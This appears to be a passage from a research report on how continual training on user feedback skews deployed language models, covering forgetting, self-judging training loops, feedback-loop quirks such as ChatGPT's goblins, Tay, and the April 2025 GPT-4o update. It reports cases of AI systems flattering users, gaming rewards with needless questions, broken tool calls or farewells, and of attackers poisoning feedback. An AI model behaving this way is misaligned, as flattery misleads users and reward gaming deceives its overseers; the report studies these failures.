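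None of these experiments poisoned a live service. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. A provider could, for example, screen out malicious users or limit how much each account contributes. Their most diluted test still gave the attacker about 1% of the ratings. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, one person's share of the feedback would normally be thousands of times smaller. The results on count suggest that this difference may matter less than it seems, but the experiments with user ratings did not test shares nearly that small.

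## Early mistakes, scarce lessons and forgetting

The order in which examples arrive matters when a company updates a model repeatedly, but hardly matters when it trains a model once on a shuffled dataset. A user whose examples arrive all at once can change a repeatedly updated model far more, or far less, than one who supplies the same number over months.

### Ten similar examples in a row

Consider a model with a single weight m, which estimates how long users want answers to be. After each example x, it moves a tenth of the way towards x:

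m ← m + 0.1(x − m) = 0.9m + 0.1x

This is gradient descent on the squared loss ½(m − x)² with a step size of 0.1, and it produces a running average. The latest example has a weight of 0.1 and one from k steps earlier has 0.1 × 0.9^k, so an example's weight halves about every 6.6 steps. Ten similar examples in a row make up 65% of the estimate (1 − 0.9^10), even if a million others came before them.

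Suppose one user supplies 10 of 100 examples. A plain average gives that user 10% of the weight, whatever order the examples come in. The running average gives them 65% if their ten examples come last and 0.005% if they come first. If every tenth example is theirs, their share varies between 6% and 15%.

The formula for the effective number of users also works for examples. For this running average it gives 19, however many examples the model has seen. Lowering the step size to 0.01 raises the effective number to 199, and ten examples in a row then get less than 10% of the weight. However, the model also takes about ten times as long to follow a real change in what users want.

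Real traffic often comes in such runs, like the bursts of templated requests in WildChat. Shuffling helps only within each shuffled batch. If a burst fills half of a five-hour batch, it still fills half after shuffling, and the next update starts from weights the burst has already changed.

### What a network forgets

A language model has billions of weights, and training on new examples changes some more than others. The model may keep an old ability through thousands of unrelated updates or lose it quickly. Researchers call severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

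Unlike a running average, a network can also remain strongly affected by its earliest examples. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) found that examples from the very start and later stages of training had more influence than those from the middle. The paper's explanation is that the early examples set up the parameters that later learning builds on. According to *Fresh in memory* (2025), a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, also linearly encode how recently it trained on the material.

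Forgetting can also affect subjects that the new data never mentions. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traced this mainly to the output embeddings of tokens that are rare in the new data. An output embedding is the set of weights the model uses to score one possible next token. A likely reason is that the next-token loss slightly lowers the score of every wrong token at each step, so the score of a token that is never the right answer keeps falling. Adam makes this worse by turning a long series of tiny gradients into steps of ordinary size. A month of updates on English-language code might therefore make a model worse at Korean.

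The remedy in that paper was to raise the small constant in Adam's denominator for these weights only. This removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable. The models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters.

The more common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into each update. In the running average, replaying one old example after each of the ten new ones lowers the burst's share from 65% to 42%. A company without the original data can have the model generate substitute examples. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier work in which this helped and cites a study that found worse forgetting in larger models. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning can leave an ability intact but cause the model to misidentify the task.

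### When a common class becomes rare

Researchers studied data that is both skewed and changing before companies trained chatbots on user feedback. Wang, Minku and Yao (2017), in *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift*, tested small classifiers that learn from one example at a time. Class imbalance means some categories are much rarer than others, and concept drift means the process generating the data changes. The mix of classes may change, as when more users start asking about code. The typical examples of a class may also change. Finally, the correct answer for a given input can change, as when a library renames a function.

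To follow the mix, their best method keeps a running estimate w of each class's share:

w ← θw + (1 − θ) × [1 if the new example belongs to the class, otherwise 0]

This is the running average from above with a step size of 1 − θ. The learner then upsamples whichever class is currently rare, as Meta did with messages that received a heart.

In one artificial stream of 3,000 examples, a class fell from 90% of the data to 10% halfway through. Afterwards, classifiers without upsampling recognised only 17% of that class's examples. With adaptive upsampling they recognised 70%. Adding either of two drift detectors, which reset the classifier when they detect a change in the data, cut this to 5% or 6%, though other detectors were also tested. Resetting discards knowledge that is still valid, and one of the two detectors raised an average of 26 false alarms per stream.

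Upsampling helped little when the correct answers changed. In another stream, the best methods recognised about 3% of the rare class after the two classes swapped definitions. Across the artificial streams, Wang and colleagues found that imbalance hurt predictions more than the other kinds of drift did. Their learners received the correct label for every example, whereas a company that trains a chatbot on user reactions first has to infer whether the model did well.

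### Training every night on the day's work

In *Learning through Discernment*, published in November 2026, Sirisilp Kongsilp tested what happens when that inference is sometimes wrong and the model trains on it every night. The study ran 127 "lives", as Kongsilp calls them, most lasting between two weeks and a year. Each began with a fresh copy of Qwen3, a small language model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each day, the model attempted 30 tasks and a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Each night, training adjusted a small set of added weights so that the model would imitate those attempts, and also replayed the 150 most recent examples.

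Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model searches for a product and buys it. A score from 0 to 100 measures how well its purchases match the requests in 50 test tasks that it never trains on. The first experiment compared judges over 14 days, with four or five completed runs per judge.

| Judge | What it uses | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score | 63 |
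| Stated verdict | The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
| None (no training) | – | 14 |

The models that judged themselves improved quickly at first, to averages of 55 without feedback and 45 with it by day 7, and then lost most of the gain. They didn't recover with more time. In five runs that each lasted a year, where the model judged itself with feedback, scores peaked at about 52 on day 6 and ended at 5, while a model trained on true outcomes ended at 61. None of the four designs for the added weights prevented the decline, although three were meant to protect old learning.

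These scores mostly measure how often the model completes a purchase. Before training, the model bought something in 19% of test tasks. After 14 days of training on true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. The models that collapsed bought something in only 4%.

### Polite failures on the first night

Kongsilp then replaced self-judgment with a separate small model that reads the user's reaction and stays fixed during a run. It receives the request, the user's next move and the user's words, but not what the shopping model did. It can also abstain, in which case the shopping model learns nothing from the attempt.

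Version 1 had learned mainly from labelled WildChat reactions. It accepted at most seven lessons per run in 14 days with simulated users who commented plainly on the outcome, compared with about 250 when the true outcome was used as the judge. Four of the five runs still ended between 34 and 59.

Version 2 learned from a much larger model's labels and faced more realistic users, who might thank the assistant for trying and then leave. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. That night, each of those three had trained on one to three failed attempts that version 2 rated as successes because the user gave up politely. In one case, the user asked for loafers, the model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly and left. Version 2 gave the attempt the top score with 92% confidence.

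Version 3 first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. On reactions recorded in the previous experiment, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for version 2. However, it recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. The comparison is also biased towards version 3, because Kongsilp built it after seeing version 2 fail and included a nearly identical give-up in the labelling guide. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) supports the general idea of abstaining, noting that a user's message may give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

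Across all three versions, seven of 20 runs learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or higher, and the exception never learned anything. The runs trained on at most six lessons on the first night, so one failure could make up most of the data.

Failures also help produce more failures. In the simulation, half of the users who receive nothing give up, so a model that buys nothing in 30 tasks a day gets about 15 such reactions. If the judge misclassifies 15.8% of them as successes, it supplies two or three new failures every night and no real successes. At version 3's rate of 1.0%, it would supply about one failure a week.

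A judge that accepts a failure on the first night will probably accept more later, so the first lesson may not be the only cause. But one of the five runs with version 3, which rarely made such mistakes, also fell to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

### Failures as cause and consequence

Kongsilp pooled 97 WebShop runs and found that those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons in the first 14 days tended to score lower on day 14 (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation was weaker, at −0.61, without the runs judged by the true outcome.

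This correlation is partly circular. A high share of failures among a model's lessons can lower its score, but a low score can also raise that share, because a model that has already collapsed has few successes to learn from. Suppose a judge accepts 50% of successes and 5% of failures as lessons. If the model succeeds at 60% of its tasks, 6% of its lessons are failures. If it succeeds at 2%, 83% of its lessons are failures.

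The correlation also comes mostly from differences between judges. Among models that judged themselves, the share of failures in the lessons ranged from 17% to 47% and final scores ranged from 0 to 54, but the two were only weakly related. The first-night comparison is stronger evidence that bad lessons do harm, because all the models started from about the same level.

### Clean lessons that faded

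Keeping failures out of the lessons worked for two weeks but not for longer. With version 3 as the judge, four of the five models scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by models trained on true outcomes. When Kongsilp extended the runs, those four fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though only 2% to 10% of their lessons over the 60 days were failures. They received about two lessons a day, while the models trained on true outcomes received about 20 and kept their scores.

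Repetition may be part of the explanation. The replay held roughly the last 40 to 50 lessons. At 20 lessons a day, that covers about two days, but at two a day it covers more than three weeks, so the model trained on the same few purchases night after night. This would fit with version 1, whose models had even fewer lessons but held their gains for 14 days, perhaps because that was too short a time for the damage to appear. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and proposes testing this directly with a model that learns from true outcomes but gets only two lessons a day.

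Replay also preserved early mistakes. The model that learned from a give-up on its first night stayed at 0 for all 60 days while it kept training on its bad lessons.

### Thanks for work that was never done

WebShop's simulated users know whether the purchase was right. But Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which the customer sees only the conversation, while the result is recorded in a database. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it, although it had not completed the task. Version 3 correctly interpreted the thanks as sincere approval and turned the failed attempt into a lesson.

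About 80% of the lessons that version 3 accepted in this experiment were failures of this kind. Reading the customers' reactions more accurately would not have helped, because the customers themselves didn't know. The model practised airline and retail tasks for 30 days, and its tests also included telecom tasks, which it never practised. The table gives the share of test tasks that the 1.7-billion-parameter model completed on day 0 and day 30, averaged over three runs.

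| Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| Version 3 | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |

Even when the true outcome determined which attempts counted as successes, the model's success rate across all test tasks fell from 23% to 13%. All its lessons were correct, but 72% of them came from airline tasks because only successes became lessons and the model succeeded more often on those tasks. The training set had more than twice as many retail tasks as airline tasks.

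This kind of imbalance can reinforce itself. If a third of the customers had airline tasks and the rest had retail tasks, airline tasks would supply 56% of the lessons at day 0's success rates and 74% at day 30's. Giving every customer equal weight in the day's work would not prevent this, because the skew arises when the judge selects the successes. Replay balanced across subjects might help, but Kongsilp didn't test it.

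The tests were small, and Kongsilp treats changes of less than about 10 points as noise. The airline gain and the retail loss under the true outcome fall within that range, but the telecom loss does not. There was also no run without training on τ²-bench, so each fall is measured only against the model's own starting score.

### Evidence from larger models

These models were all small, the users were all simulated, and most conditions had only three to five runs. The judges also differed in more than accuracy. On WebShop, a model got a second attempt after a rejected one, except when the true outcome served as the judge, and successful second attempts became extra training data.

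The decline under self-judgment also occurs in a larger model. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. On one set of problems, it improved about as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then deteriorated. It eventually gave nearly the same final answer to every problem, which maximizes the reward for agreement. On two other sets, its best scores matched those from training on correct answers. A small set of problems with known answers was enough to tell when to stop training.

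Verified lessons have also worked in larger models, though over short periods. *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with 4, 9 and 30 billion parameters for three nights. A stronger model corrected the day's attempts, and software checked the corrections by running them in a simulated environment before the agent learned from them. A further stage used reinforcement learning on pairs of original and corrected attempts.

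After the third night, the smallest agent scored 45 on tasks from the first day and 51 on tasks from the third, although the training never replayed old conversations. Its overall score was 41, compared with 22 for the best competing method. The 30-billion-parameter agent gained less, scoring 21 compared with 14. But three nights are too few to rule out a decline like the one in Kongsilp's runs, which appeared only after two weeks.

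*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model over more rounds, using selected plans from earlier versions. Within five generations, the model solved more than twice as many planning problems. The paper warns that when users do the selecting, their choices act as a hidden reward that developers may find hard to control.

In Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues' *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a model learns from a user's next message without a separate judge. For each token of its earlier answer, the method compares the probability the model gave that token with the probability it gives once it has seen the user's reply:

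log π(token | conversation, reply) − log π(token | conversation)

Training makes the token more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. When a user changes the subject, the difference is close to zero, so the model learns little from that message. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 random WildChat conversations slightly improved its instruction-following and lowered its score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts by only 0.6 points. However, the method does not distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model.

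The same model learned three compatible preferences in sequence, over 500 simulated interactions each, without losing the earlier ones. Forgetting is therefore not inevitable when new lessons don't contradict old ones. When a simulated user's preference flipped after 250 interactions, a 4-billion-parameter model quickly reversed its behaviour. In another test, the smaller model needed only 50 interactions to beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons. Learning this fast is useful in a personal assistant, but in a shared model it could let 50 consecutive messages from one user change the answers everyone else gets.

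Researchers have also repeatedly updated models using interactions with real users. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) reports that a model improved by learning from people's implicit feedback over a long deployment, though on a deliberately small task. At much larger scale, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes successive versions of a chat model that Meta released to the public. Engagement rose with most versions but fell with version 12, even though a reward model trained on user traffic scored that version higher in more than 70% of comparisons. The developers concluded that the chat model had overfitted to the traffic used to train the reward model. They now compare the first reward model's scores with those of a second, trained on internal traffic, and treat a large gap as a warning.

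## How skewed data changes deployed systems

When a company trains a model on the model's own answers, a slight preference for some trait, such as a pet phrase or a habit of agreeing, can grow with each update. This is a feedback loop, because the model's outputs shape the data used to train it or its successor.

### How a rare trait can take over

Suppose one in 1,000 of a chatbot's answers contains a nautical metaphor. Users slightly prefer these answers, so each one is 1.5 times as likely as any other answer to enter the next training set. The next model trains only on that set and copies its mix of answers exactly. If a share p of answers has the metaphor in one round, the share p′ in the next round follows from

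p′/(1 − p′) = 1.5 × p/(1 − p)

The odds start at 1 to 999 and grow by half every round. They reach 1 to 1 after ln 999 / ln 1.5 rounds, or about 17.

| Round | Share of answers with the metaphor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 15 | 30% |
| 17 | 50% |
| 20 | 77% |

The metaphor could seem like a harmless quirk for the first ten rounds, but after ten more it appears in most answers. Seventeen rounds would take three and a half days with Composer's five-hour cycle, and more than three years at the pace of GPT-4o, which was updated five times in its first year.

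Growth is slower if users choose between only a few answers. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses a loop in which users pick their favourite from a set of generated images and the next model trains on the picks. Suppose images with some trait win 60% of comparisons against images without it, odds of 1.5 to 1. If each choice is between two random images, the trait's share grows by a factor of only 1.2 per round while it is rare, and takes about 37 rounds to reach half. Larger sets bring the factor closer to 1.5. The paper proves that a loop without other training data converges on the outputs with the highest reward, and that the variation in reward disappears.

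Data from outside the loop can stop the growth. If a share λ of each training set comes from outside and has the metaphor at the original rate of 0.1%, the frequency of a rare trait multiplies by about 1.5(1 − λ) per round, which is below 1 when λ is more than a third. With half the data from outside, the metaphor levels off at 0.2% of answers, but with a fifth from outside, it climbs to about 40%.

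*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for loops in which the model's outputs also change what users like. When the model trains only on outputs that users picked, whichever output has an early advantage eventually takes over. With enough reference data, the system instead settles into the same stable mix wherever it starts.

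In the metaphor example, the factor of 1.5 would change with people's tastes. It could rise as they get used to the metaphor, or fall below 1 as they tire of it, which would make the metaphor rarer again. They may tire of it late, though, because they rate one answer at a time, and a phrase like this annoys them mainly by appearing in many answers.

Outside data may also contain the trait already. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. A company that uses recent public text as its reference data therefore brings in some habits of earlier models, possibly including models it built itself.

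Tendencies can also spread from one model to another. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) simulated two image models that trained partly on each other's outputs. Selecting more strongly for warm colours in one model's data raised that model's reward but lowered the other's, because both began to produce warm-toned images sooner.

Users who select outputs maliciously don't always change the loop's final outcome. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), the average reward for genuine users still rises as long as the attackers' preferences correlate positively with theirs. If the correlation is negative, the reward may oscillate and stay below its maximum.

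### Popularity in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, have the same kind of loop. They learn from choices that their own suggestions influence. Suppose two equally good films have 51 and 50 views. The system recommends the first to 1,000 people, and a tenth of them watch it. That film now has 151 views, about three times as many as the other, and a system that retrains on these numbers will treat it as the better film. Researchers call the tendency to over-recommend popular items popularity bias.

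*Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) ran three algorithms through repeated rounds on MovieLens 1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings. The first recommended the most popular films that a user hadn't seen. The second based its recommendations on users with similar tastes, and the third, Bayesian personalised ranking, learned to rank films for each user. The average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds with all three, so personalisation didn't prevent the drift towards popular films. The rise seemed fastest with Bayesian personalised ranking, which started with relatively varied recommendations but came to cover fewer films.

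Other simulations had similar results. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) cites several in which popular items became more popular and unpopular ones less so. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated online shopping and music streaming with implicit feedback and regular retraining, two features of real platforms that many earlier studies had left out. Its simulated users followed recommendations at a fixed rate, and the variety of what each user consumed fell over time with every recommender tested.

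A similar loop can affect groups of users. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a sampling feedback loop in which the training sample under-represents part of the population, so the system works less well for those people. If they then use it less, their share of the next sample shrinks further. Occasional users of a chatbot could disappear from its training data this way.

Growing popularity is not always a problem. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that nobody should expect every item to be equally popular, and that popular items are often good recommendations. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) adds that the loop can bring a high-quality item to more people. But it is hard to tell whether an item is popular because it is good or because the system kept showing it. View counts can't show which,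 since both films in the example were equally good. To find out, a company would have to show both films equally often to a random group of users.

Recommenders are only partly comparable to chatbots. A recommender can make a film more popular without changing the film, whereas a language model that learns a turn of phrase in one kind of conversation may start using it in others.

### Tay and the repeat command

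Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Tay began posting racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft deleted many of them and took the bot offline about 16 hours after its release. There is little public evidence for the common claim that Tay proves a few hostile users can corrupt a model that learns from conversation.

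Much of Tay's worst output involved no learning. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) searched through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest came from users telling it to "repeat after me". Anyone could make Tay post any sentence this way, so these tweets don't show what Tay would have written by itself.

Tay also posted some offensive messages that users had not dictated. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it linked him to Hitler. But its messages were inconsistent. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and also wrote that it loved feminism.

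An unprompted remark by Tay could have come from that day's conversations, from the public data Microsoft had used to build Tay, or from a clumsy recombination of words in the user's question. The closest thing to official confirmation that Tay learned from these conversations is Microsoft's statement that "as it learns", some of its responses were inappropriate and reflected how some people were talking to it.

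Later accounts disagree about whether Tay learned from the skewed data. According to a case study in MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems), reproduced in PromptRiskDB, coordinated users skewed Tay's dataset through the repeat command, and Tay then used the same language with innocent users. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that attackers exploited the command and that the only evidence of bad learning is a few illogical replies.

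The sceptical reading fits the public record better. If Tay learned from the abuse, unprompted offensive replies to uninvolved users should have become more common during the day. We can't tell whether they did from a handful of striking examples out of 96,000 tweets. Microsoft's records might be enough, but the company has not published an analysis of them. Tay's failure clearly shows the danger of a command that lets strangers dictate a bot's posts, but it remains unknown whether skewed training data contributed.

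### The April 2025 update of GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. After seeing early usage and user feedback, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

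The thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward was one of several changes, which also included better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

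A small example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has the rest, the flattering answer scores higher when

0.3w > 0.1(1 − w)

which means when w exceeds 25%. Two changes that each move 15% of the weight from the primary reward to signals like the thumbs would pass separate tests, but together they would make training favour flattery.

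OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such tests included thumbs ratings, so the update's good results came partly from the same signal used to train it. No test before release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well. It now treats behaviour problems as a possible reason to block a launch, even when A/B results are good.

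OpenAI didn't attribute the problem to power users or outliers in either of its explanations. Users choose whether to click thumbs up or down, so skewed data may have contributed, but weighting all users equally would probably not have removed the problem. Wu and colleagues review experiments with 2,405 participants in which validating advice made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet participants rated the validating assistants higher. They didn't choose whether to leave a rating, so the preference for validation doesn't depend on who chooses to give feedback.

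Wu and colleagues also describe an experiment that helps explain why ordinary tests missed the change. After researchers fine-tuned five language models to sound warmer, the models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The models also affirmed false beliefs more often, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

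ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is the closest published case to the nautical metaphor. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. OpenAI found the increases while checking the model for verbal tics, after users had complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked staff to include both words in the check. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

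Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it. The Nerdy prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explains part of the difference.

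Training explained more. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs containing either word higher. That percentage doesn't measure how strong the preference was, so it can't replace the factor of 1.5 in the loop model.

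OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins became more common under that prompt, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion without it. Some model-written answers containing creature words then went into the supervised fine-tuning data, and later models learned to imitate them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics.

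*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how such habits spread by fine-tuning two small language models on four behaviours, one of which was mentioning goblins. Each behaviour was trained under 15 different system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models, and each model was also tested under the other prompts. The goblin habit spread widely when it was trained under "You are a helpful assistant", but training under some other prompts kept it mostly confined.

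The researchers attribute this to a default persona that influences a model's answers under every prompt. Before training, they measured how far each training prompt's internal state in the model was from the model's state without a system prompt. The larger this distance, the more the behaviour was limited to its training prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

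The experiment's results can be consistent with the ChatGPT case because the two used very different measures. After training under a playful prompt, the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others on average, so the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt. OpenAI reported relative growth. If mentions rise from 1% to 10% of answers under one prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% under the rest, the final gap is almost ten points, yet both rates have grown tenfold. Across hundreds of millions of users, even the lower rate produces many mentions of goblins.

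Earlier training also affects how far a habit spreads. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins, first without a system prompt and then with one, the gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Once a habit is part of the default persona, training it in a special context seems to strengthen it everywhere. If so, reusing goblin answers in general fine-tuning data would be especially risky, although the experiment used much smaller models and training text that always contained the word.

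The researchers also tested a way to contain such habits by adding a penalty that keeps the model's answers under a reference persona close to its answers before training. In a reinforcement learning experiment with a reward that the model could cheat, the penalty cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that, as a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex to avoid goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless clearly relevant.

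OpenAI says a badly chosen reward started the habit, and reusing the model's answers made it more common in later training data. Its explanation doesn't involve unequal activity among users. Retiring Nerdy removed the source of two-thirds of the mentions, but it couldn't change what the models had already learned.

### Composer's clarifying questions

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and Jackson and colleagues explain that it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Suppose the reward is 1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user undoes, and 0 for a question. If the user keeps an edit with probability p, the average reward for editing is 2p − 1, so asking a question has the higher average reward whenever p is below 50%.

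Composer should ask a question when a request is vague, but the original reward function did not penalise questions even when the request was clear, no matter how many the model asked. The team noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate. Without the change, the rate would have fallen steeply.

Here the reward may have skewed the data. If Composer asks questions instead of attempting difficult edits, the next batch contains fewer such attempts, and the model gets less evidence about which difficult edits it could have done well.

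Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to pull off in live use than in simulation, because real users want their work done. Each trick in effect becomes a bug report that helps the team improve its training. But users' displeasure helps only if it affects the reward or someone looks at a chart that shows it. Composer also learned to make broken tool calls to avoid bad scores, and Meta's model learned to say goodbye because farewells attracted heart reactions.

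### Two less certain cases from 2026

Chinese users of ChatGPT have complained about its stock phrases, including a promise to "hold you steadily through whatever comes". Futurism's *Don't Fall* reports that the model also uses a slogan from the shopping platform Pinduoduo that asks people to help cut a price. The article repeats a suggestion from Wired that the cause may be mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few kinds of output, and that this bias comes from the people who train the models. If that is right, it would fit the loop model, in which repeated selection removes variety, but the preferences involved would be those of trainers rather than heavy users.

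Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and replaced it three days later under the same name because the model kept repeating tool calls. According to Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi counted cases where a single response called the same tool more than once with identical inputs, and the rate varied with the software that ran the agent. They do not connect the repetition to skewed interaction data. Because the name stayed the same, anyone who compared the model's answers from 24 and 26 September was comparing two different models.

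### Telling the causes of drift apart

Behavioural drift is an unintended change in how a deployed model behaves across successive updates. The first thing to rule out is a change in the users. How often a behaviour appears overall depends on both the mix of requests and the model:

overall rate = Σₜ (share of requests of type t) × (rate of the behaviour on type t)

Suppose a chatbot offers emotional reassurance in 40% of conversations about personal problems and in 2% of all others. If personal problems grow from 5% to 15% of conversations, the overall rate rises from 3.9% to 7.7% without any change in the model. OpenAI described a similar shift in 2025, noting that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

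Running the old and new models on the same saved requests separates changes in the model from changes in its inputs. Both kinds of change occurred in the goblin case. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less after OpenAI retired Nerdy, because the model no longer received the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 never had that prompt, so the later rise in mentions must have come mainly from the model itself. In the GPT-4o case, the change appeared within days of an update, too fast for a gradual shift in what people ask.

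If the model has changed, the company can retrain it in two ways to find out why.

| Test | What it changes | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed users | Only the requests | The old model shows the same rise on the new requests |
| Skewed data | Only the weights of users and requests, to match a stated target | The behaviour goes away although the reward is the same |
| Wrong reward | Only the reward | The behaviour goes away although the data has the same skew |

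Cursor came closest to the last test when it changed Composer's reward and the editing rate stabilised. OpenAI removed the goblin reward and filtered the data at the same time, so we can't tell from its fix how much each contributed. None of the companies has reported retraining a model while changing only how users are weighted, which would show how much heavy users or unusual raters had mattered.

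Even a full set of tests may not identify a single cause. Suppose training favors flattery only if the thumbs reward has more than 25% of the weight and companionship chats supply more than half of the ratings. Retraining with either condition corrected would then remove the flattery, so either one could be mistaken for the whole explanation. A model that flatters may also attract more companionship chats, which would make the next set of ratings more skewed than the last.

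## Which users a shared model should learn from

Whether data is imbalanced depends on the target. In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot users, the ten heaviest users write 71.6% of the messages. That share is right if every message should count equally, but about 72 times too large if every person should. A third target weights each case by what is at stake for the person asking, so the right share depends on what the messages are about.

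### The case for each target

The argument for counting every use equally assumes that a company trains a model to answer people's requests better, that an improvement of a given size is worth the same on any request, and that next month's requests will resemble this month's. If all three hold, training should improve the average over requests, as the standard objective already does. The second assumption is the weakest. Suppose an update makes the ten heavy users' answers slightly better and everyone else's worse by the same amount. The average rises because those ten people send about 2.5 times as many messages as the other 990 combined.

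Users sometimes want incompatible things from a shared model, such as long answers and short ones. If typing more doesn't give someone a stronger claim to decide how the model behaves, each person's data should have the same total weight. This is the reasoning behind one person, one vote, and it has the same drawback, which is that eighty people with a mild preference outvote twenty who badly need the opposite.

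Weighting by stakes avoids that result. It assumes that mistakes do far more harm in some conversations than in others, and that a model can't improve at everything at once, so training should concentrate on the most harmful mistakes. But interaction data doesn't record how much harm a mistake does. Someone at the company has to estimate it, and they can easily confuse strong reactions with high stakes. For example, a user may be furious that a chatbot won't praise a politician, even though the refusal does them no harm.

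### Developers, small languages and people in crisis

Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages from 100,000 people in a week. A hundred developers send 2,000 messages each, and 200 speakers of a small language send ten each. Another 150 people send ten each, and a third of their messages show signs of suicidal planning. To give more weight to messages where more is at stake, the company counts each message in the small language five times and each message with signs of suicidal planning 200 times.

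| Messages | Share if every use counts equally | Share if every person counts equally | Share if weighted by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the developers | 20% | 0.1% | 18% |
| In the small language | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| With signs of suicidal planning | 0.05% | 0.05% | 9% |

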